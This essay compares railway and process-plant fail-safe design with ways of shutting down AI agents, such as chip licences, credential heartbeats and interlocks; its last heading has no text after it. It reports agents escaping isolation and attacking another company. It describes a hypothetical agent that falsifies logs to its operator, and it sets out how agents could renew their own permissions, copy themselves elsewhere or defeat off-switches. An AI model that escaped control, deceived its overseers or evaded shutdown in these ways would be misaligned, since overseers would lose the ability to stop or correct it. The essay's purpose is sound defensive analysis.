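# Fail-safe engineering in railways and process plants, and what it offers for shutting down AI

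## What fail-safe means and what it means to shut down an AI agent

A fail-safe system is designed so that its foreseeable failures lead to a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing the harm its designers are guarding against. The usual first example is a railway semaphore signal, in which a wire pulls the arm to "clear" and gravity returns it to "danger" if the wire snaps. Railways and process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, have built a large body of practice on this idea, and a separate one on who may halt a running machine and how.

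Lawmakers have recently begun to ask for something similar from artificial intelligence. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) points to the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state, and to a bill in the US Congress called the AI Kill Switch Act. The wording leaves unclear what a safe state is for a piece of software, or even which part of the software to stop.

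### Where the safe state lies

A train can reach a safe state simply by stopping. In *Fail Safe*, a paper he read to his fellow signal engineers, H. W. Hadaway (1967) attributed part of the railway's standard of safety to its ability to stop trains when equipment fails. He observed that aircraft do not have this option.

A reactor vessel in a chemical plant is harder to shut down safely. It can also be brought to a safe state, but until then it may hold hot, pressurized material that is still reacting. An operator who just cuts the power or closes a valve can set off a runaway reaction, so the plant has to be shut down in steps, in the right order.

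An aircraft in flight can reach a safe state only by landing, and it must keep working to land. Engineers call a system fail-operational if it keeps working after a failure because stopping would be costly or dangerous. Uruguay's aviation authority, DINACIA, applies the term to an automatic landing system if its remaining parts can still complete the approach and landing after a failure. The European regulator, EASA (2022), asks for a demonstration that an automatic landing can go ahead safely after any single engine fails, with no help from the pilot.

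Aviation also calls its general approach "fail-safe", but uses the term for aircraft that can survive a failure in flight, rather than for machines that stop, as a railway engineer might expect. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a manufacturer should assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however improbable that is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. One of the main ways to do so is redundancy, such as a second engine or a second hydraulic system.

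Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found a similar muddle in the car industry and cleared it up with a little notation. Let *f* be some combination of faults. The system's operability, *o(f)*, is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still doing its job, 0 if it is in a safe state but has stopped doing its job, and −1 otherwise. A system is then:

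- fail-safe for *f* if *o(f)* = 0
- fail-operational for *f* if *o(f)* = 1 and it performs at least as well as a fault-free system should
- fail-degraded for *f* if *o(f)* = 1 but it performs less well than that
- fail-unsafe for *f* if *o(f)* = −1

Their worked example is an electronic steering system with two motors. If motor A develops a fault and drops to zero torque, it has failed safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B can supply the full range of torque alone, and fail-degraded if B can supply only part of that range but enough to drive safely. So a single fault can stop one component while the whole system keeps working normally.

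A system is fail-safe only for the faults that somebody listed, and Stolte and colleagues point out that one uncovered combination is enough to stop an entire system from being called fail-safe. Hadaway's signal circuits, for example, turn the signal red if a wire breaks or the supply fails, since those are the most common faults. But in a circuit of this form, a rarer fault, in which current strays in from a neighbouring circuit, can produce a false green.

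### Stopping too little and stopping too often

A false green is a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves the system running, or able to run, when it should stop. Railways call this a wrong-side failure. Engineers call an automatic move to the safe state a trip, and a stop that happens without a real hazard a spurious trip. Good fail-safe design makes spurious trips far more common than dangerous failures. In the American figures for 1965 that Hadaway quotes, railroads recorded 28,082 signal failures on the restrictive side and 52 in which a signal wrongly showed proceed, or about 540 to one. Hadaway's own ratio of roughly 4,600 to one doesn't match these counts. He infers from it that London Transport might expect a wrong-side failure every nine years or so, but at 540 to one the same reasoning gives about one a year.

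Engineers can reduce dangerous failures further, but doing so causes more spurious trips. Take a relay (an electrically operated switch) that must open to stop a train. Suppose it sticks closed with probability *q* when it should open, and falls open with probability *s* when it should stay closed. If two such relays are wired in series, current flows only when both are closed. A dangerous failure then requires both to stick, which has probability *q*². A spurious trip requires only one of them to fall open, which has probability 1 − (1 − *s*)², or very nearly 2*s*.

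If *q* = 1/1,000 and *s* = 1/100 (both invented numbers), adding a second relay in series cuts the chance of a dangerous failure from one in 1,000 to one in a million, but raises the chance of a spurious trip from one in 100 to about one in 50. Wiring the two relays in parallel instead cuts the chance of a spurious trip to one in 10,000, but doubles the chance of a dangerous failure to about one in 500. London Transport chose the series arrangement for the Victoria line, where the trains were to drive themselves, and Hadaway accepted that this would make the circuit less reliable.

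The trade-off isn't a law of nature. Three channels with a majority vote can bring both figures down together, provided that somebody pays for the third channel and that the channels fail independently of one another. (The *q*² above needs independence too.)

Several of the engineers who discussed Hadaway's paper thought a spurious trip could do more than waste time. E. A. Rogers pointed out that when signals fail, even to red, staff have to move the trains on their own judgment, which is less safe than letting the equipment do it. R. A. Hope, an editor at *The Railway Gazette*, argued that a railway too ready to stop would lose passengers to the roads. Hadaway's table of British deaths in 1964 gives 0.22 passenger deaths per thousand million passenger-miles by rail, against 12.6 by private car and taxi. A passenger who switched from train to car would therefore have taken on more than fifty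 times the risk per mile, though Hope did not estimate how many would switch. J. P. Coley noted that nuclear operators already tried to keep their reactors running through as many faults as possible, because shutting down and restarting cost so much.

### Action, reward, policy and value

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, for example by running code, moving files or sending messages. Developers shape much of this behaviour with a training method called reinforcement learning.

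An *action* is anything the system can do at a given moment, such as a warehouse robot turning left or a language model issuing a command to a computer. The *reward* is a number that some scoring procedure attaches to the results, for instance one point per parcel delivered. The *policy* is the rule that maps each situation to the probability of each action. And the *value* of a situation is the total reward one can expect from there onward under a given policy, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less:

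*V* = expected value of (*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …), where *γ* lies between 0 and 1.

Training adjusts the policy so that actions leading to higher value become more likely. The reward is a number in an update rule, and the machine need not enjoy or want it.

A shutdown still affects this sum. Suppose the robot earns one point per step and *γ* is 0.9. If it runs indefinitely, the value of its situation is 10. If somebody switches it off after three steps, the value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 2.71. The update rule doesn't distinguish between points earned by taking a better route and points earned by staying out of reach of the person with the off switch, so training can strengthen both behaviors if both raise the total. Whether it does depends on the algorithm and on how the training treats interruptions.

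Once a developer has released a language model, its weights (the numbers that encode the policy) usually stay fixed, and it no longer learns in the sense just described. But an agent built on one reads its instructions, its files and the output of its own commands, and it can plan around what it finds there. An agent might therefore adapt to a stop mechanism slowly through training or quickly within a single task.

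### The model, the harness and five kinds of shutdown

A language model by itself only produces output. If that output is a request to send an email, the email goes out only when a program with access to the mail account carries out the request. That program, called the harness, runs the model, holds the credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open accounts) and carries out the requested actions. Perez concludes that because the harness is conventional software, conventional measures will stop it, whatever the model produces.

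This seems right, but it assumes the model cannot reach the harness or get around it. According to Perez, in July 2026 some 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another in an internal test found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion from its own side without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

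Bloomfield and Rushby, who come to AI from the engineering of critical systems, would say that a model should not be assessed in isolation. Safety belongs to a system in its environment, which is why, as they note in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), American regulators certify airplanes, engines and propellers but never software separately. By that standard, we cannot judge whether a model is safe to shut down without knowing which harness it runs in, which accounts it can access and what it is doing at the time.

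"Shutdown" can accordingly mean at least five different things:

1. Ending a process. An operator kills the running program, and one copy of the agent stops. Other copies carry on, as do any jobs it has scheduled elsewhere.
2. Revoking credentials. The model may go on producing requests, but the accounts no longer open.
3. Cutting power to the chips. Everything on those chips stops, including other people's work. A copy in another data centre does not.
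4. Withdrawing a model from all users. The service ends, though the developer still has the weights and can bring it back.
5. Halting training. The developer stops updating the weights, which does nothing about versions already in use.

The fourth has already happened. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, a much broader stop than the government had ordered. It finished restoring access on July 1.

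None of the five is the safe state by definition. An agent that stops halfway through a job may leave instructions that other systems are still carrying out, and in that respect it is more like the reactor vessel than the train.

### Perez's four types of stop

Perez sorts stops into four types, each with a typical machine.

| Type | Typical case | What stopping involves | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|---|
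| Simple | Escalator | A button; stopping is immediate and generally safe | Anyone present |
| Sequenced | Process plant | A staged shutdown; an abrupt stop is itself hazardous | Qualified operators, regulators, courts |
| Networked | Railway | Cords, brakes and signals that need coordination across the line | Passengers can raise the alarm; drivers and controllers can trigger a stop or confirm an alarm |
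| Distributed | Agentic AI | Several places to intervene, none of which halts the whole | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for a part |

Even on an escalator, having a stop button doesn't guarantee a prompt stop. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Somerville, Massachusetts, station, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, it was stopped within about two minutes, though two incidents can't establish that the campaign made the difference.

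The types do not form a straightforward ranking. Perez says stopping a railway is hard in a different way from shutting down a plant, but not necessarily harder. Agentic AI can combine the difficulties of all the other types, since a stop may have to follow a sequence and also reach several companies at once. The system may also model the stop mechanism and work around it, a difficulty none of the other types has.

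### A machine that adapts to its protection

"A train resists stopping only through momentum," Perez writes. The law already deals with people who evade controls. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, cheated in emissions tests only because the company's managers and engineers had programmed them to.

Safety engineering relies on the same assumption, mostly without stating it. The FAA's definition of the external events that a manufacturer must consider excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. Calling a whole system fail-safe, in the sense used by Stolte and colleagues, requires knowing every combination of faults in advance. Showing that a critical system meets its specification depends largely on understanding how it works in every circumstance, which Bloomfield and Rushby say is "seldom feasible for learned behaviours".

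In the two-relay example, the probability of a dangerous failure was *q*² because one relay sticking did not affect the other. If the relays guard a machine that can find out about both and act on what it finds, the machine's own behaviour is a single cause that can defeat both, and the figure of one in a million no longer applies.

AI agents may not generally resist being stopped; experiments have produced such behaviour, but mostly in contrived settings. Fail-safe engineering can still help against agents that do resist. If an agent has no way to restore a revoked key, the key stays revoked whatever the agent has learned. Some fail-safe arguments rest on facts like this, but others have worked only because signals, brakes and valves do not adapt to the devices that stop them. We need to work out which arguments still hold when the machine can learn, and what could replace those that don't.

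## Systems that stop when power or signal is lost

Many nineteenth-century railways kept their signals at clear and moved them to danger only when there was something to protect. This practice proved dangerous in a snowstorm on 21 January 1876 at Abbots Ripton, on the main line north of London. A signalman set his signals to danger while a coal train backed into a siding, but snow and ice had frozen the arms at clear. An express from Scotland ran past them into the coal train, a second express coming the other way hit the wreckage, and at least thirteen people died.

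British railways then reversed the default, so that a signal stood at danger until a signalman cleared it for a particular train. An arm could still freeze at clear just after a train had passed, but because it now spent most of the day at danger, it would usually freeze in that position.

Engineers use the term "de-energise to trip" for systems that need power or a signal to keep running and trip when it is lost. Nobody has to send a stop command, and often only a weight or a spring has to work. Much still depends on how the weight acts. Hadaway compared two kinds of semaphore. In one, the arm rises to show clear and falls back to danger under its own weight. In the other, the arm drops to show clear, and a counterweight connected by a rod lifts it back to danger. Both rely on gravity, but a broken rod or a lost pin can leave the second arm at clear.

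### The track circuit

To set signals automatically, a railway has to detect where its trains are. The American engineer William Robinson built a system for this in 1870 in which an empty track sent no current to the signal. A broken wire therefore looked exactly like an empty track. In 1872 he turned the circuit round, and most later ones follow his second design:

1. A battery applies a low voltage to the two rails at one end of a section of track. Insulated joints separate the section from its neighbours.
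2. Current flows along one rail, through the coil of a relay at the far end, and back along the other rail.
3. The coil holds up the relay's moving part, which closes the contacts for the green light.
4. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails. The current takes this shortcut and the coil loses its supply.
5. The moving part falls under its own weight. The green light goes out and the red one comes on.

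A dead battery or a cut wire has the same effect on the signals as a train. So does a broken rail in most places, because the battery and the relay sit at opposite ends of the section. Perez describes how British train crews can use the same circuit after an accident by clipping a short wire across the rails, which automatically sets the signals behind them to danger.

Other failures leave the signal green. A power surge can weld the relay's contacts together, so British engineers made one contact of each pair from carbon. In one relay a loose washer jammed the contacts, and in another a plastic case warped in the heat and held them up. Rust, sand or fallen leaves can insulate the wheels from the rails, so that the train doesn't connect the two rails electrically.

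As an exercise, Hadaway drew a signal circuit that someone might design if they knew nothing about fail-safe practice and only wanted to save power. It uses current only to detect a train and show red. It works correctly until a wire breaks, and then it can show a false green. But it handles stray currents better than the standard circuit, because they turn it red. Signal engineers kept the standard circuit and put a lot of work into cable sheaths and fuses to keep stray currents out.

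Even the standard design has a weak point, because a red lamp needs electricity. If the lamp fails, the driver has to notice a dark signal. Hadaway thought that only a trainstop, or something equivalent, made the system fully fail-safe. A trainstop is an arm beside the track that a spring raises whenever the signal is at danger. The raised arm applies the brakes of any train that passes it.

A much more serious failure killed nine people in Washington, D.C., on 22 June 2009, when a Metro train ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station. The driver of the moving train was among the dead. The stationary train was on a track circuit that showed the track as empty. Federal investigators found that the circuit's electronics had developed an oscillation, which reached the receiver without going through the rails. They found that the receiver registered it as the normal "empty"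 signal. The circuit had been faulty since technicians replaced a component five days earlier, and trains had passed over it undetected before one stopped there and was hit.

At Fort Totten, the train's axles connected the rails as they should, but the receiver was getting its signal from somewhere else. De-energise to trip didn't help because it protects against the loss of a signal, and the receiver never lost its signal.

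### The automatic brake and the spring-return valve

On 12 June 1889 a Sunday-school excursion train stalled on a hill outside Armagh, in the north of Ireland. The carriages' brakes worked only while the carriages were connected to the locomotive. The crew decided to take the train up in two parts, and when they uncoupled the rear carriages, the brakes on those carriages came off. A hand brake and some stones under the wheels failed to hold them, and they rolled back down the hill into the next train. About eighty people died.

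Parliament passed a new railway act within months. Perez notes that the act let the Board of Trade require "self-applying" continuous brakes on passenger trains.

The automatic air brake meets this requirement by storing energy in every carriage. A compressor on the locomotive fills a pipe that runs the length of the train. Each carriage has its own tank of air and a valve that responds to the pressure in the pipe. While the pressure stays up, the valve fills the tank and keeps the brakes off. When the pressure drops, the valve sends air from the tank to the brake cylinder, which presses the brake blocks against the wheels. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe. A burst hose has the same effect, and if the train breaks in two, both halves stop.

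A closed tap between two carriages is more dangerous because it traps air in the pipe behind it. The pressure there stays up whatever the driver does, so the rear carriages don't brake. A driver who brakes repeatedly on a long descent can also empty the tanks faster than the compressor refills them. Because air leaks, brakes that came on correctly can release hours later on a parked train, as happened before the Lac-Mégantic disaster of 2013.

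Process plants often use a spring where a railway signal uses gravity. In a shutdown valve on a fuel line, for example, an electric coil holds a small pilot valve in position so that it lets compressed air into a cylinder on the main valve. The air pushes a piston against a strong spring and keeps the main valve open. If the current stops, the pilot valve lets the air out and the spring closes the main valve. A power cut or a severed cable therefore shuts off the fuel, as does a loss of air pressure from a split tube or a failed compressor.

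The fuel keeps flowing if the main valve has seized after months in one position, if the spring has broken, or if a blocked vent traps the air in the cylinder. A worn seat can let fuel through even when the valve has closed. The valve stays open in normal running, so nobody can see these faults without testing it.

The designer also has to decide which position is safe. A fuel valve should normally spring shut, but a valve that supplies cooling water to a hot reactor should usually spring open. Sometimes a system shouldn't act when it loses power. Many fire-suppression systems need power to act, because a false release can do damage. Perez points out that de-energise to trip is the dominant practice in process plants but that the main technical standard doesn't require it.

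### Silence after a detonator

Railways applied the same principle to messages between people. Before radio, railwaymen carried detonators, small explosive charges that clipped to a rail and went off when the next train ran over them. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, required the guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying detonators at set distances. A driver who heard one had to stop and then proceed with caution. If he received no further signal, the silence "must be considered equal to the exhibition of a Danger Signal".

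Only the second half of this procedure is fail-safe. A driver who hears a bang and then nothing assumes the worst, but a driver who hears no bang carries on at full speed, even if the guard is still walking. At three miles an hour, the guard takes fifteen minutes to walk three-quarters of a mile. As trains became faster, the guard had to walk further, and railways eventually replaced most of his work with telephones, radio and the wire clip.

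### Chips that need a licence to run

Like the guard, anyone who wants to switch off distant AI chips needs the order to arrive. But a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can block an order to stop. For this reason, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls a licence that needs renewing the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. The chip runs only while its licence is valid, so the issuer can stop it by not renewing the licence.

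Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out a circuit that would do this. He calls it a deadman's switch, the name of the railway devices that stop a train when its driver no longer responds. Each chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks", and each block would control some minor but essential operation, such as routing data to the left or right. Every block works through the same cycle:

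1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authority, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number with a secret key and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry. If the licence is valid, the allowance goes up by a fixed amount.
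5. Each operation takes one off the allowance. At zero the block stops doing its job, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Petrie wants so many blocks because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic next to them, and then do it again on the next chip. This works only if the blocks don't share a weakness, so he recommends building several different designs into each chip.

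If the network goes down, the chip stops once its allowance runs out. Even a brief power failure resets the allowance to zero, and the chip stops until it receives a new licence. If someone destroys every copy of the authority's signing key, the chips stop permanently, so Petrie suggests keeping backups of the key in several places.

The attacks he considers are mostly ways to keep a chip running without permission:

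- An attacker might use an old licence again. The random number prevents this, because each licence is good for one number only.
- Software might use only those parts of the chip that no block controls. Petrie's answer is to audit the layout before manufacture.
- A voltage spike or a laser pulse might make a block skip its check. The attacker would need to do this to thousands of separate circuits, which could make their checks at random times.
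- An ion beam can rewire a circuit, but the features on advanced chips are smaller than most such tools can resolve.
- Somebody in the supply chain might add a back door. Petrie proposes taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for one.
- A thief with the signing key could issue unlimited licences. Requiring several parties to sign together would make the theft harder.

Licences also depend on sound cryptography, so Petrie suggests using several algorithms and including some blocks that use none.

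The main adversary he considers is a secret, well-funded group, perhaps with a billion dollars, trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips. He treats a hostile state as a harder case. Both are people with physical access to the chip. A program running on the chip can't use an ion beam, though it may be able to request a licence.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists embedded off-switches among the mechanisms that still need research and have no working prototype. It cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms of this sort would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the chips to be in use.

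A weaker licensing system might be possible sooner. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a firmware update might add licences to existing chips, and an authority could deliver renewals on a physical drive to a site with no internet connection. These licences would be very unlikely to withstand tampering by a state, although security cameras around the chips might help. Ansari also describes a scheme in which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. This may not be restrictive enough, because ten thousand chips at 1% can still do roughly the work of a hundred at full performance, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

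### Credentials that need a heartbeat

A similar scheme can control an agent's access to other systems without new chips. Agents often delegate work to sub-agents, each with its own credentials. If an operator shuts down the parent agent, the sub-agents may keep running until their credentials expire, which can take an hour with a common kind of access token.

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) ties sub-agents' access to a signal from their parent agent. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a short message called a heartbeat, and a sub-agent must attach a recent heartbeat to each request. The receiving service checks the signature with a stored public key and the heartbeat's age with its own clock, so it doesn't need to contact any other system. With a maximum age of 30 seconds, the sub-agents lose access at most 40 seconds after the parent stops, plus any error in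 the clocks.

Deochake tested this with five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. After he killed the parent, agents with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in about 45 seconds and could have gone on for most of the hour. Agents that needed heartbeats, with the limit tightened to 20 seconds, made 48 calls in about 12 seconds and then none. In another test, he gave an agent a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep working. The agent obeyed, but all ten of its attempts failed.

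Forty seconds is still a long time for software. Both groups of agents made about four calls a second, so they would make about 160 calls in 40 seconds, compared with more than 14,000 in an hour.

Deochake also simulated the opposite problem, in which the network loses heartbeats and a service turns away an agent that should have access. When one heartbeat in ten was lost, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. This seems too high, since an agent has to miss four heartbeats in a row to lose access, which should happen about 0.01% of the time. The difference is probably a start-up effect. An agent that misses its first heartbeat has no earlier one to rely on, which would raise the expected rate to about 0.12% over a run of 100 intervals. The simulation also assumes that losses are independent, but a real network fault may cut off every agent at once. If the fault lasts a minute, they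 will all stop.

The dangerous failures are a slow clock and a stolen signing key. If a service's clock runs 30 seconds slow, old heartbeats look fresh and the 40-second limit becomes 70 seconds. If someone steals the parent's signing key, they can produce heartbeats for as long as they like, and the operator has to contact every service to have the key rejected. Deochake proposes keeping the key in secure hardware that doesn't release it.

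Heartbeats also control only those actions for which a service checks them. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that queues a job before its operator shuts it down. The operator cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the process exit, but another machine may still carry out the queued job. In the paper's tests, a scheduled action of this kind still went through when the operator only cancelled the task, and also when the operator withdrew the permission centrally but changed nothing at the receiving service. It failed when the receiving service explicitly blocked anything under the old permission.

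Zhu and Wang propose that the operator's software report one of three results: stopped, not stopped or indeterminate. If a service doesn't answer, the result is indeterminate, however long the operator waits. As in the detonator rule, silence counts as danger.

### How long a permission should last

Suppose an authority gives a data centre a 72-hour licence at nine on Monday morning and decides a minute later that the chips must stop. It can refuse to renew the licence, but the chips may run until nine on Thursday. At four calls a second, agents could make about a million tool calls in that time. With a one-hour licence, the chips would stop by ten on Monday, but any network fault lasting more than an hour would cause a spurious trip.

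If a licence is valid for a time *L* and the authority renews it for the full *L* every *R*, the longest delay before a stop is *L*. The licence may already be *R* old when a fault begins, so the chips are certain to keep running only through faults that last up to *L* − *R*.

| Permission | Valid for | Renewed every | Longest delay before a stop | Longest outage it always survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
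| Deochake's heartbeat | 40 seconds | 10 seconds | 40 seconds | 30 seconds |
| One-hour licence | 1 hour | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 50 minutes |
| 72-hour licence | 72 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | 48 hours |

More frequent renewal narrows the gap between the last two columns, but the outage a system can survive is always shorter than the delay it allows before a stop. If chips must keep running through a two-day outage, stopping them may take more than two days.

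Petrie suggests longer licences, lasting days, so that people have time to restore communications. His allowance is also measured in operations rather than hours, so one that lasts 72 hours at full load would last 30 days at a tenth of the load. An authority that wants a firm deadline therefore needs a licence tied to a clock that the chip's owner can't slow down.

Operators can also avoid spurious trips by storing permissions in advance. In Deochake's simulation, giving agents three heartbeats ahead of time cut wrongful refusals from 0.15% to 0.01%. But the stored heartbeats remain usable after the parent has stopped, so they also lengthen the delay.

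A better compromise is to send a direct order to stop and keep the expiring licence as a backstop. Deochake's design includes such an order for when the network is working. The chips or agents then usually stop quickly, and the 72-hour expiry matters only if the order doesn't arrive or somebody ignores it, which is likely when an AI system has escaped its operator's control.

### Cutting power to data centres

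Cutting the grid supply may not stop an AI system, because data centres are fail-operational, designed to keep working through a failure. A railway signal turns red when it loses power, but a data centre switches to batteries and then to generators. Engineers have spent a lot of money on this backup because customers want data centres to stay up. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University, cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

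The report lists six escalating responses: monitoring, revoking the system's credentials or network access, shutting down the model, having the data centre's operator shut down the building, forcing network companies to cut the building off, and disconnecting it from the grid. The fourth response can also cut the backup power, because the operator controls the generators. But the operator may be unwilling or unreachable, and a court order takes time. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power quickly.

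In one example, a mid-sized firm adapts an agent for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials for itself. The original developer has no control over the adapted version. The firm notices nothing, because the agent feeds it false logs.

Backup power would not keep licensed chips running after their licences expired, because a generator can replace grid electricity but not a signed licence. In the Brown example, though, somebody would still have to know that the agent was misbehaving before refusing to renew the licence.

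### Agents that renew their own permission or run elsewhere

In 1995 saboteurs moved a rail out of line near Palo Verde, Arizona. The gap should have broken the track circuit and turned the signal red, but they had connected the separated rails with a wire, so the current kept flowing. The driver got no warning and the train derailed. The circuit would have detected a rail that broke by accident, but the saboteurs knew how it worked and could defeat it.

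An agent that can renew its own permission is in the saboteurs' position. If it can reach the signing key, it can issue itself a licence without attacking the cryptography. Secure hardware prevents it from copying the key, but the agent can still issue itself a licence if it can get the hardware to sign one. Heartbeats are a particular worry because the parent in Deochake's design is itself an agent. Its heartbeat shows that it is still running, and a parent that avoids shutdown will keep sending it, so somebody outside has to be able to stop the parent first.

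The agent may not need the key if the company renews the licence with a script that approves every request. The licence would then stop the chips when the network fails, but not when an agent misbehaves. Putting a person in charge of renewals is better, as long as that person has accurate information. The firm in the Brown example would have kept renewing because its logs were false.

Requiring several approvals helps only if they are independent. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) consider an agent that writes a new version of itself and gets it approved by several certifiers with different names, all of which the agent controls. Their protocol therefore checks who ultimately controls each certifier. If an agent may spend 100 units and two successors each inherit that permission, together they can spend 200, so the protocol makes copies divide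 the original allowance. Restoring an old version may also bring back permissions that its operator had revoked, so the protocol treats a restored version as a new agent with no permissions of its own. These protections cover only actions that pass through the protocol's checks.

An agent can also escape a shutdown by moving to hardware that these systems don't control. An expired licence stops only the chips that need one, and many chips wouldn't need one during the years it would take to replace existing hardware. A lost heartbeat cuts off access only to the services that check for it. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They say some agents already seem able to move to almost any device, and they think pulling the plug is unlikely to work against those.

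Expiring permissions may even help an agent of this kind, because they give it warning. An air brake starts to act as soon as the hose bursts, whereas an agent that can see that nobody has renewed its 72-hour licence has up to three days to copy itself elsewhere. Shorter licences leave it less time, but they also stop more agents that have done nothing wrong.

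## Interlocks that allow an action only when conditions are proved

A valid licence or heartbeat lets an agent take any action within its permissions until time runs out. An interlock blocks each individual action until stated conditions are proved. Railways have used interlocks at junctions since the mid-nineteenth century, first with steel bars that jammed a signaller's lever, then with relays, and since the late 1980s mostly with software. Engineers call the whole arrangement at a junction an interlocking.

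### One route through a junction

Suppose a train has to leave a main line for a branch. A typical interlocking handles the move like this:

1. The signaller requests the route. The interlocking refuses if another train already has a route that crosses it or needs the same points (the movable rails that send a train one way or the other) in a different position.
2. Motors move the points, and a lock holds them in place.
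3. Contacts at the points detect where the rails have actually gone. If a stone keeps a rail from closing, the signal stays red, even though the motor received its order.
4. Track circuits prove that the route is empty.
5. The interlocking proves that every signal that could send a conflicting train into the route is at red, and holds it there.
6. The signal clears. In a relay interlocking, each condition closes a contact, and the contacts sit in series in the signal's circuit. If any of them opens, the signal goes back to red.
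7. The train passes the signal, which returns to red behind it. The points stay locked until the train has left them, and then the interlocking releases that part of the route for other trains.

A signaller who cancels a route as a train approaches can turn the signal red at once. But the points stay locked until the train has had time to stop, because the driver may already be too close to stop before the signal.

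### Double switching and the wire at Clapham Junction

Contacts in series can interrupt only the current that flows through them. If a stray wire feeds current into the circuit beyond the contacts, the signal can clear even when the contacts are open.

Double switching makes this less likely by putting contacts in both the wire that carries current out to a relay and the wire that brings it back. When a condition fails, the contacts in both wires open. A stray feed on the outgoing side then has no way back to the battery, so the signal can't clear without a second false connection on the return side. One crushed cable could still cause both false connections. Double switching needs more wires and contacts, so railways have often used it only where they thought the risk justified the cost.

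The circuit for signal WF138, near Clapham Junction in south London, was switched on only one side. On the morning of 12 December 1988, a crowded commuter train passed that signal and ran into the back of a stationary train, then struck a third train coming the other way. The accident killed 35 people and injured nearly 500.

Hidden (1989), in *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident*, traced the failure to a single wire. Two weeks before the accident, a technician had rewired the circuit so that current for the signal passed through a relay that opened whenever a train entered the section ahead. He should have removed an old wire that bypassed this relay, but he left it connected at one end, and the loose end touched its old terminal. Current could therefore still reach the signal through the old wire while a train was standing in the section.

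British Rail had written instructions that should have prevented this. One required installers to insulate and secure loose wires, but the technician had never received it. Another required testers to count the wires on each relay, but many of them didn't believe it was in force and tested only whether the equipment worked. A count will find a loose wire that such a test can miss because the wire happens to be hanging clear. Hidden recommended that the count always be done by someone who had not done the wiring.

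A similar problem occurred in 2017, when a train leaving London Waterloo sideswiped another at low speed, killing nobody. According to Modern Railways' *Informed Sources*, people working on the signalling had made unauthorised changes that bypassed the interlocking. RAIB's *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), from Britain's rail accident investigators, notes similarities to Clapham and expresses concern that the industry may be forgetting the lessons of that accident.

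### The restart on the Cambrian line

Software can still receive false evidence, even though it can't have a loose wire. The Cambrian lines in Wales have no lineside signals. A computer in the control centre at Machynlleth radios each train its permission to proceed and its speed limits, which appear on a screen in the cab.

Just after 11 p.m. on 19 October 2017, a train requested a stretch of track that the computer had already given to another train. The programmers had not foreseen this situation, but they had written the software to restart when it met a conflict it couldn't resolve. It issued no permissions while it restarted. These fail-safe restarts were happening ten to twelve times a year.

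But the restart also erased seven temporary speed limits, which the computer kept only in volatile memory. According to RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a second computer was supposed to send the limits again. A signaller was then supposed to compare the limits on a screen with a printed list and press a button to let trains run. The button was itself an interlock, since the software was supposed to keep it disabled until the limits matched.

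One part of the second computer's software both sent the limits and supplied the information on the screen. That part failed, probably because of a corrupted database. The limits never arrived, but the screen still showed them as in place. The button became available, and the signallers let the trains run.

Three trains used the line the next morning without any driver reporting a problem. The fourth train went through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h. The limit was there to give people at a level crossing enough warning of a train. Nobody was hurt, and the driver reported the fault.

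The designers had included the signaller's check because the second computer alone did not meet the required level of safety. The check could improve safety only if the screen had its own source of information, and RAIB found that neither main specification explicitly required this. A French high-speed line using related equipment avoided the problem by storing the limits in permanent memory. At Machynlleth, staff now use a separate data logger to check the limits after each restart.

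### Approval pauses in agent software

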